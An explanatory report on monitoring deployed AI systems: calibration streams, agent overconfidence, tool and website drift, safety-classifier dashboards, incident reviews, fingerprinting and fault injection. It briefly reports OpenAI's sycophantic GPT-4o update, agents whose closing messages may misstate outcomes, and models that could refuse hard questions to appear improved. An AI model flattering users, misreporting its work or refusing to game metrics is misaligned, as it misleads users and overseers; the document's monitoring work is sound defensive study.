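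The fresh stream consists of new questions each month about recent events, each labeled with the date its answer became known. The number of questions on each subject should stay the same from month to month, to avoid the shifting mix that complicates the Polymarket results. Some questions should concern facts that have recently changed, like the Vietnamese provinces, because a model is more likely to give a confident wrong answer to these than to questions about events it has never heard of. If the system can search the web, the team should run the questions with and without search, to see whether searching makes up for what the model doesn't know. If accuracy is 80%, 30 questions a month measure it to within about 14 percentage points, and 400 to within about 4.

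The live stream is the random audit of real traffic, with each case labelled by task and difficulty. The team should report the model's accuracy and calibration on it twice, once unadjusted and once reweighted to the mix of cases at launch. For the assistant whose share of hard questions rose from 20% to 60%, accuracy at 90% confidence falls to 72.8% unadjusted and stays at 85.6% when reweighted. Users now experience the lower accuracy, but the unchanged reweighted figure shows that the model has not become worse at either kind of question.

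For each stream, the team should track accuracy, average confidence, the share of refusals, the AUROC within each task, and the Brier score with its parts. It should report refusals separately because a model that starts to refuse hard questions will otherwise appear to improve. Every record should include the model version, the full prompt, the source of the confidence figure and the marking rule. If the rule changes, the team should re-mark the stored answers so that a stricter rule is not mistaken for worse performance.

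Comparing the streams helps to locate the cause of a problem:

| Fixed questions | Fresh questions | Live traffic, raw | Live traffic, launch mix | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse | The system has changed |
| Stable | Worse | Worse | Worse | The model's knowledge is out of date |
| Stable | Worse | Stable | Stable | Knowledge is out of date, but few users ask about recent events |
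| Stable | Stable | Worse | Stable | Users ask a harder mix of questions |
| Stable | Stable | Worse | Worse | Users ask new kinds of question that the task labels miss |

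## Checking whether agents know when they will fail

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line. A team can mark each answer a chat assistant gives, but an agent may take 50 steps to produce a single result, which is often laborious to check. Confidence here means the probability that the whole task will succeed, not the probability that a single answer or step is correct.

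### One outcome after many steps

If every step of a task has to succeed and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 98% | 81.7% | 36.4% | 13.3% |

If an agent's success rate per step slips from 99% to 98%, a dashboard that tracks steps shows a one-point drop, but success on 50-step tasks falls by 24 points. An agent that still reports 99% confidence at each step is then overconfident by one point per step, which compounds to 24 points over the whole task.

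Task outcomes are scarce, but each one provides more information about this change than a step does. If the team knows the original rates, it needs about 32 task outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting the fall with one test at the 5% level, compared with nearly 1,000 labelled steps.

Real steps are not independent, so a per-step success rate alone doesn't determine task success. A 99% rate per step could mean that 99% of 50-step tasks succeed, if errors cluster in a few tasks, or only 50%, if no task has more than one error. Agents also recover from mistakes. If they repaired half of their failed steps, the same slip would lower task success from 78% to 61%.

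### Tools and websites that change

An agent can also get worse because something it depends on has changed. Many agents reach their tools through programs called MCP servers, which follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside software. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, tested remotely hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1%. When they simulated such updates, task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

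Unlike a dead server, a tool with a changed default may not return an error. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which lets an agent create a code repository without specifying whether it should be private. Version 1.3 makes such a repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. Both accept the same call, so a rollback to 1.3 could publish code that the user expected to stay private. Agents are also poor at noticing such faults. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values from tools far less often than explicit errors.

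Websites change too. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, with the same tasks and data but designs imitating different eras of the web. After training on the oldest design, the small open model Qwen-3 4B completed 23.0% of tasks on that design and 9.7% on the fifth. Without that training, it completed 22.0% and 18.8%, respectively. Success rates varied less between versions for agents that read the page's text than for agents that used marked screenshots. One model's success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% with screenshots and from 20.4% to 27.8% with the page's code.

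The tool and website experiments measured agents' success but not their confidence. If an agent's confidence stayed level while its success fell this much, it would be poorly calibrated, but nobody has yet recorded both as the tools changed.

### Overconfidence on coding tasks

Agents can be badly calibrated even when nothing around them has changed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability that the work was correct, once before the work began and once after reading the finished code. In a third version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

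| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

One hundred tasks are enough to establish overconfidence of 34 to 55 points but too few to rank the methods by AUROC, since each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06. The estimates made before the work had the higher AUROC for all three models, even though the estimating agent had seen less, but no single difference is significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewing agent more confident and draws its attention away from how hard the task was.

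Platt scaling cut GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but recalibration cannot improve how well the scores rank successes above failures. That ranking was only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58. If the scores were normally distributed, nearly all the correct probabilities of success would lie between about 23% and 49%, so a team that wanted to accept work automatically at 80% confidence would never accept any. The team would learn little from the recalibrated probabilities beyond the fact that about a third of tasks succeed.

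Instructing the models to search for bugs lowered the calibration error to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but roughly doubled the cost per review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence about equally for good and bad work, so recalibration could have achieved the same improvement. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered confidence more on failed work, which would help distinguish failures from successes, though the difference could be due to chance.

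Asking several models does not solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The measured overconfidence also depends on when the agent is asked for an estimate. The researchers asked for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run.

| Model | Confidence at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Actual success |
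|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Claude was 10 points overconfident halfway through a run and 10 points underconfident at three-quarters. At some point in between, its observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio would have looked perfect, even with an AUROC of about 0.52, barely better than chance. Confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so the drop did little to distinguish them. A team that measured confidence at a different point in the run from one month to the next could mistake the change in calibration for drift.

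### When confidence becomes informative

The contrast between early and late confidence is sharper in longer tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on difficult research questions, with up to 80 tool calls allowed per question. The agents stated their confidence at every step. The figures below cover runs of at least 11 steps.

| Point in the run | Mean confidence | Success | ECE | Mean AUROC |
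|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 77% | 31% | 0.46 | about 0.60 |
| End | 65% | 31% | 0.34 | 0.85 |

At both points, the calibration error almost exactly equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate, which happens only when confidence is too high in practically every bin. At the end of a run, the agents' confidence was badly inflated but still ranked runs well by their likelihood of success, and recalibration can correct the inflation. Halfway through, confidence was inflated and the ranking was weak. Token probabilities did no better at that point, and combining five signals in one classifier did not help.

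Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing their approach during a run. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching, 87% of runs contained at least one phrase such as "let me try a different approach", and the average run had 8.5. Confidence at step 10 often referred to an approach that the agent had dropped by step 20. Confidence began to track the outcome only after the last change. This evidence is not conclusive, because harder questions could cause both more switching and worse predictions, but the pattern also held among questions of similar difficulty.

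Early confidence had some predictive value on command-line tasks, where three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through. Commands change files, so an agent can't abandon an approach as freely as it can abandon a search, and the agents did switch approaches less often. These AUROCs are also higher than most of those for SWE-bench Pro, but that study used different tasks and models, and a second agent gave the estimates.

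For research tasks, it is better to wait until a run finishes before acting on low confidence. Flagging every finished run with confidence below 90% would catch 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs would have failed. In the experiments, restarting such runs produced more correct answers than interrupting agents whose confidence dipped during a run, for a similar number of steps.

### What changed between model releases

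Calibration has improved as companies have released new models, but ranking has improved less consistently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, files and reasoning. From τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they used 26 airline tasks. Each model attempted every task five times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 when it finished. Three of the study's twelve reliability measures use those ratings, and a higher value is better for each:

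- calibration = 1 − expected calibration error
- discrimination = AUROC, but with no credit for tied pairs
- Brier = 1 − Brier score

An agent that always reports 90% confidence would score 0 under the paper's printed discrimination formula but 0.5 under the usual one, so a team should check which version its software calculates.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models on both benchmarks, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally rose on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed flat and fell in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was still no better than chance for deciding which results to accept, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The comparison is also noisy with 26 tasks. If all five attempts at a task ended the same way, the standard error of an AUROC would be about 0.10.

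These differences between models do not measure how any deployed agent decays. An agent's calibration could worsen or hold steady as its tools change, whether it runs on a newer, better-calibrated model or an older one. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning agents at regular intervals to find out which happens.

The differences do matter when a team upgrades its model. On GAIA, most models were overconfident to some degree, but Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. A correction that lowered its predecessor's confidence would make Opus 4.7's calibration worse, so a team should refit the correction every time it changes models.

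Faulty labels can also make an agent look overconfident. The original τ-bench had 50 airline tasks, and researchers had earlier found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, predictability improved more than any other aspect of reliability.

### Learning confidence from whole runs

If an agent's stated confidence is poor, a separate estimator may do better. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculate 48 features from the token probabilities of an entire run, including the model's certainty in the first and last steps and how much it fluctuated in between. A logistic regression trained on runs with known outcomes then estimates the probability of success from these features.

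The table shows how the estimator performed when trained on one set of tasks and used on another. HotpotQA has factual questions that need several sources, MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice academic questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions.

| Trained on | Used on | ECE | ECE if trained on target | AUROC | AUROC if trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
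| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven other sets | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

The third row clearly shows calibration failing while discrimination holds, although it involves a change of task rather than the passage of time. The Brier score rose from 0.090 to 0.349, an increase of 0.259. Overestimating every run by 50.4 points would add 0.504², or 0.254, so the error was probably close to uniform. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a difference in reasoning between multiple-choice and open questions. A much lower success rate on the harder exam would have a similar effect. In either case, recalibrating on a few dozen outcomes from the new tasks would correct most of the error. Training on seven varied datasets gave better calibration on GAIA than training on GAIA itself,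 but worse ranking.

Alternatively, developers can train the agent to state its confidence more accurately. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt each task several times in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Hathidara labeled each step with the final outcome of its attempt and trained the agent with a reward for a low Brier score at each step. Task success stayed at about 20%, while the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version.

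Much of that gain came from the agent learning that success is rare. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The ranking also improved, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. This was mainly because the agent got better at recognising hard tasks. It did not get detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second text game, TextWorld, it did improve at this in the early steps, but only after new training in that game, so the result does not show that trained confidence carries over to a new environment.

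In the experiment, about 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to a successful attempt, because failed attempts lasted longer. A dashboard that averages over steps would report a success rate less than a third of the true one. In recorded runs, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, matching or beating the trained confidence in two of three environments. Reaching a late step predicts failure whatever the agent says, so comparisons should use the same step in every run.

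Many operators can use neither method. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) points out that most commercial services hide token probabilities, repeated sampling at every step costs too much, and training needs labelled runs. The remaining option is to ask the agent how confident it is. Matsnev proposes asking for two numbers, its confidence that the next action will help and its confidence that the user's request is complete. An agent that doubts the request is complete should ask a question, while one that doubts its action may need to proceed more carefully.

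### What to log for each task

A team cannot reconstruct an agent's confidence after the fact, so it has to save the estimates before it knows the outcomes.

| When | Record |
|---|---|
| Before the first step | Task type, model version, full prompt, predicted success, and whether the request seems complete |
| At each tool call | Tool name, server version, a fingerprint of the input, response time, output size and any error code |
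| At fixed step numbers, such as 10 and 30 | Predicted success, asked in the same words every time |
| After the last step | Predicted success, number of steps, and any restart or human intervention |
| When the outcome is known | Success or failure, who or what judged it, the date, and the severity of any harm |

The checkpoints should be step numbers because the team can't know a run's halfway point until the run ends. Tasks that finish early never reach step 30, so the team should also report the share of tasks that reach it.

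*MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends most of the fields for tool calls and advises servers to announce their version. A team can then check whether success or confidence changed after an update, though it would have to compare the releases to find a changed default. Where a default could do harm, the agent should state the setting explicitly, for example by requesting a private repository.

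The recorded outcome should reflect what actually happened, such as whether the database now holds the right booking, not what the agent's closing message claims. Each restart needs its own record, because otherwise a success on the third attempt is used to score the confidence the agent stated on the first.

Severity needs its own column because some failures do much more harm than others. Rabanser and colleagues weight rule violations as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and subtract the average harm per task from 1 to get a safety score. Four low-severity violations in 100 tasks give a score of 0.99, and so does one high-severity violation. A team should count high-severity failures separately and note the agent's confidence in each. A rule that sends low-confidence work to a person would not stop an agent that is 95% confident when it deletes the wrong files.

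## Testing a monitoring dashboard for the failures it would miss

An agent's logs help only if somebody notices when they change. In most organisations, people watch for changes on a dashboard, a page of charts with alarms on some of them. A team can find out which failures its dashboard would miss before they happen, first by working through possible failures on paper and then by injecting faults into recorded data.

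### What teams watch

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) lists what teams systematically record, based on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce.

| What teams record | Sessions, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Predictions, such as the share of cases predicted positive | 6 |
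| Model inputs, such as the share of missing values | 5 |
| Actions, such as how often the system intervenes | 4 |
| Outcomes, such as the share of visitors who buy | 4 |
| Serving, such as response time | 3 |

Calibration is not on the list. The outcomes are mostly business results, which practitioners found hard to attribute to the model. In two sessions, teams had a written limit on the base rate, such as between 4% and 6%.

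Published advice covers more than these teams do. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, 39 of them websites for monitoring tools. It lists calibration among the properties to monitor in predictive models, and adds relevance, toxicity, token use and cost for systems that generate text. But of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 have no formal evaluation of it, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested it in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from vendors and other unpublished sources. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 studies by an overlapping team, found that performance and drift get far more attention than responsible use, which includes fairness.

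Many teams also collect scores from automated judges and ratings from users, but the users who leave ratings are not representative. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes a workshop participant who expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy ones to answer.

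### A safety classifier with constant error rates

Suppose a classifier screens messages to a chat assistant. It catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1% of messages are harmful, the classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages in every 100,000. It also flags 990 harmless messages, so 48% of its 1,890 flags are correct.

Now harmful messages fall to 0.1% of traffic. Out of 100,000 messages, the classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 8% of its flags are right. Because this is label shift, neither the error rates nor the AUROC have changed. Reviewers now read 12.1 flagged messages for every harmful one they find, up from 2.1.

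Whether this matters depends on what the team does with flagged messages. The number of harmless messages flagged has barely changed, so a team that only reviews flags is mainly wasting time, but one that suspends accounts automatically now suspends about eleven innocent users for each guilty one.

A different fault can change the error rates but not the AUROC. Suppose an update to the serving software (the programs that run the model and deliver its output) multiplies or divides the odds implied by every reported probability by five, while the flagging threshold stays the same. The last two columns of the table show the result, assuming the classifier was calibrated at launch and its scores are normally distributed, with equal spread for harmful and harmless messages.

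| Per 100,000 messages | At launch | Harmful messages fall to 0.1% | All odds × 5 | All odds ÷ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful messages caught | 900 | 90 | 958 | 798 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 990 | 999 | 2,973 | 275 |
| Total flags | 1,890 | 1,089 | 3,931 | 1,073 |
| Share of flags that are right | 48% | 8% | 24% | 74% |
| Share of harmful messages caught | 90% | 90% | 96% | 80% |
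| Share of harmless messages flagged | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 99.5% |
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 1.60 |

When the odds are five times too low, the classifier misses 202 harmful messages instead of 100. Yet accuracy and the share of flags that are correct both improve.

The number of flags falls by 42% when harmful messages become rarer and by 43% when the classifier's odds are too low. A team that watched only the flag rate, as many do, could not tell a drop in harmful messages from a classifier that had begun to miss a fifth of them. The O:E ratio distinguishes the two cases because it falls far below 1 when harmful messages become rarer and rises well above 1 when the odds are too low.

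Calculating that ratio requires outcomes for messages the classifier did not flag. A simple random sample of these is nearly useless here, because in 1,000 messages reviewers would find about one harmful message at launch and two after the odds fell. Sampling just below the threshold, which in this example is a reported probability of 6.2%, works far better. Among 300 messages with reported probabilities between 1.3% and 6.2%, reviewers would find about 9 harmful ones at launch, 37 if the odds were five times too low, and one if harmful messages had become rarer.

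### Which panel shows which failure

The next two tables test a dashboard for this classifier against six failures. A judge model grades a sample of decisions each day, users can complain, and people label an audit sample within two weeks. "Visible" means a panel changes within about a day, and "delayed" means it changes once labels or complaints arrive.

These panels need no labels:

| Failure | Uptime, latency and cost | Input drift | Flag rate |
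|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages become rarer | Invisible: each message takes the same work | Invisible: only 0.9% of traffic changes | Visible: flags fall by 42%, but the cause is unclear |
| Messages become harder to classify | Invisible: a hard message need not be longer | Visible if topics or wording change | Invisible if new false alarms offset new misses |
| The model or serving software changes | Visible only if speed or price changes | Invisible: users send the same messages | Visible if most scores move the same way |
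| Conversation history stops loading | Visible as lower cost, because inputs are shorter | Visible: the share of empty fields jumps | Visible if most scores move the same way |
| Opposite errors in two language groups | Invisible: the workload is the same | Invisible: the messages are the same | Invisible: extra flags in one group offset missing flags in the other |
| The judge becomes lenient | Invisible unless the judge's own cost changes | Invisible: the classifier's inputs are the same | Invisible: the classifier's decisions are the same |

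These depend on somebody's verdict:

| Failure | User ratings | Judge score | Overall accuracy | O:E ratio by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages become rarer | Invisible: wrong flags are as common as before | Invisible: about 99% of decisions are still right | Invisible: it rises by 0.1 points | Delayed: it falls to 0.26 |
| Messages become harder to classify | Delayed: wrongly flagged users complain, but nobody reports a miss | Invisible if the same messages fool the judge | Delayed, and faint if the errors are misses | Delayed, if the groups separate hard messages from easy ones |
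| The model or serving software changes | Delayed if false alarms rise, invisible if they fall | Visible if the judge is accurate and runs separately | Delayed if the odds rise, invisible if they fall | Delayed: it moves against the scores |
| Conversation history stops loading | Delayed if false alarms rise | Visible if the judge still gets the history | Delayed, and faint if the errors are misses | Delayed, if predictions become too high or too low |
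| Opposite errors in two language groups | Delayed: complaints come from one group | Invisible: the average hides the difference | Invisible if gains offset losses | Delayed: above 1 in one group, below 1 in the other |
| The judge becomes lenient | Invisible: users never see its grades | Visible, but it looks like an improvement | Invisible: people supply the labels | Invisible, for the same reason |

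The O:E ratio by group can respond to all five faults in the classifier's performance, but always late. The faster panels can show that something has changed but rarely what, so a team needs both. The team also needs the human audit of the judge's grades to catch a drifting judge.

### What two companies' checks missed

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, shows how long a partial failure can last. One bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and its impact grew from 29 August. A separate bug affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3. The company credited detailed user reports with helping it identify and isolate the bugs.

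A fault in a small share of requests is hard to see in an average. Suppose a bug affects 2% of requests and cuts the share of good answers among them from 80% to 50%. The overall share falls only from 80% to 79.4%, and a team would need about 35,000 labelled answers for an 80% chance of detecting the drop with one test at the 5% level. If the team could single out the affected requests, fewer than 20 labelled answers would be enough. Teams should therefore record which server and software version handled each request, and compare quality across servers and versions.

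Calibration monitoring alone would not have made such a bug easier to find. If the model's confidence stayed at 80%, the overall calibration gap would be 0.6 points, which is as hard to detect as the fall in accuracy and requires the same labels.

The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 were hard to find partly because three changes affected different users at different times. At first, Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It had tested one of the changes, an instruction to keep answers short, for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no loss. When it ran a broader set during the investigation, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. If that was a fall from 80% to 77%, an evaluation would need about 1,400 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

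One of those faults probably did affect an ordinary operational measure. The bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning also stopped requests from reusing stored input, which costs less to process. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a cost chart that separated those sessions from the rest might have pointed to it. Calibration monitoring could also have helped, but only if it used real task outcomes and separated the sessions in the same way.

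*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. Before launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results from users.

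The user ratings were not an independent check, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added those ratings as a training signal. A model trained partly to win approval should score well on them even if its advice gets worse. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Calibration monitoring would probably have missed this as well, because most flattering replies have no correct answer to compare with the model's confidence. The exception is when a user states something false and the model agrees. A team can test for that by asking the model each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user suggesting a wrong answer, and tracking the difference in accuracy. OpenAI responded to the failure by adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and committing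 to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

### Fingerprinting a model from outside

A company that rents a model through another company's servers can't inspect the model or its serving software, but it can check whether the outputs have changed. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system called Stability Monitor that does this:

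1. It sends a fixed set of prompts to the model, several times each, for a total of 800 short requests. It converts each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. The vectors form a fingerprint.
2. Every few hours it takes a new fingerprint and measures its distance from the first one, prompt by prompt. It adds up the distances.
3. It shuffles the old and new responses to each prompt together, splits them at random and measures the distance again. If few random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the model's behaviour has probably changed.
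4. It combines the evidence from successive fingerprints using e-values, as PITMonitor does. When the evidence passes a limit, it reports a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

The distance for each prompt is the energy distance,

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where X and X′ are old responses, Y and Y′ are new ones, and E is an average. It compares the gap between old and new responses with the variation within each set. Suppose a model answers a question with either 7 or 8, half the time each, and a new version answers 7 in 80% of cases. With 7 and 8 as the vectors, the distance is 2 × 0.50 − 0.50 − 0.32, or 0.18.

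If the new version answered 7 in only 20% of cases, the distance would also be 0.18. So if 7 is the correct answer, a large improvement and a large decline look the same, because a fingerprint shows that behaviour has changed but not whether it got better or worse.

Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change on models they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour. They detected four of the changes at the next fingerprint: a different model family, a new version, different serving software and less precise arithmetic. A small reduction in temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, took 18 fingerprints to detect.

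They also monitored commercial providers of one open model, Kimi K2. In November 2025 the service run by Moonshot, the model's creator, was completely stable, while nearly every fingerprint from another provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm. Constant alarms are of little use to an operator, who can't tell a new fault from the usual instability. In December the monitor flagged a change at a third provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

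Fingerprinting also misses faults that don't affect its own requests. The Claude Code changes did not affect Anthropic's API, so a monitor connected to the API would have missed them. A bug that affects 2% of requests would change only about 16 of the 800 responses, a much smaller change than those in the tests, which altered the model for every request. Like any fixed set of questions, a fingerprint also cannot reveal outdated facts or a change in what users ask. It is a good way to decide when to run a larger evaluation, which should include calibration.

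### What official texts ask for

None of the official texts below requires a team to monitor calibration. The NIST report sets no requirements. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers to map open problems in six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Calibration would fit under functionality, where the problems include setting baselines and alarm thresholds, detecting drift and finding reliable outcome labels. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who called the measurement and recording of uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

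The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them. Providers must collect and review experience from the systems' use to identify any need for immediate corrective action, according to the definition reproduced in *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The original Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for binding rules on a standard monitoring plan. In July 2026, the European Union replaced that requirement with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers still need a written plan as part of their technical documentation. But neither the definition nor the amended paragraph on the plan names a performance measure, so a plan could track accuracy alone.

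The duty's start date is less clear. The amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I, which other EU safety laws already cover. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus* concludes that monitoring and incident reporting have applied to some Annex I products since 2 August 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the later dates, because the amendment also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A provider of such a product would be safer to start monitoring now.

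### Injecting faults into recorded data

The tables of failures and panels are predictions, and a team can check them by replaying its own records with known faults.

1. **Choose a stable period.** It should cover several months and include predictions, outcomes and the date each outcome arrived. During the replay, the dashboard should see an outcome only from that date onwards, because otherwise every delayed alarm will look immediate.
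2. **Replay the records unchanged.** Any alarm is probably false. Repeating this with weeks drawn at random from the records gives a false alarm rate for each panel.
3. **Inject one fault at a time.** Start each fault on a random date, and try a small, a medium and a large version.
4. **Record the results.** For each alarm, note whether it went off, how many days it took, and how many wrong decisions the system made in the meantime.
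5. **Ask someone to diagnose the fault.** That person should see only the dashboard and not know what the team injected.

Each kind of failure needs its own method:

| Failure | How to inject it |
|---|---|
| Lower base rate | Delete a random 90% of the cases with the event |
| Harder questions | Resample the records so that hard cases rise from 20% to 60% |
| Changed model or serving software | Run the stored inputs through an older or compressed version of the model |
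| Missing inputs | Blank out a field and run the model again, because the stored predictions used that field |
| Opposite errors in two groups | Raise the log-odds in one group and lower them in the other |
| Drifting judge | Change a random fifth of the judge's "wrong" grades to "right" |

The next table shows what the results should look like for the safety classifier. For each measure, it gives the week in which the expected value passes its limit, assuming 100,000 messages a week and labels that take two weeks to arrive.

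| Alarm | Harmful messages fall to 0.1% | All odds × 5 | All odds ÷ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of flags changes by more than 20% | Week 1 | Week 1 | Week 1 |
| AUROC falls by 0.01 | Never | Never | Never |
| Accuracy falls by 1 point | Never | Week 3 | Never |
| Fewer than 40% of flags are right | Week 3 | Week 3 | Never |
| More than 20 harmful messages among 300 just below the threshold | Never | Never | Week 3 |

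If a classifier began to miss a fifth of harmful messages, a team without the last alarm would get only one alert, for a drop in the number of flags. Reviewers who investigated would find that a higher share of the flags were correct than before, and might well close the case.

A replay cannot reproduce the complaints users would have made, or outcomes that would have differed if staff had acted on different predictions. It also covers only the faults the team thought of, so someone outside the team should add a few others in secret. An alarm has to reach someone who can act on it, and the team can test this by sending an unannounced alert to whoever is on duty and timing the response.
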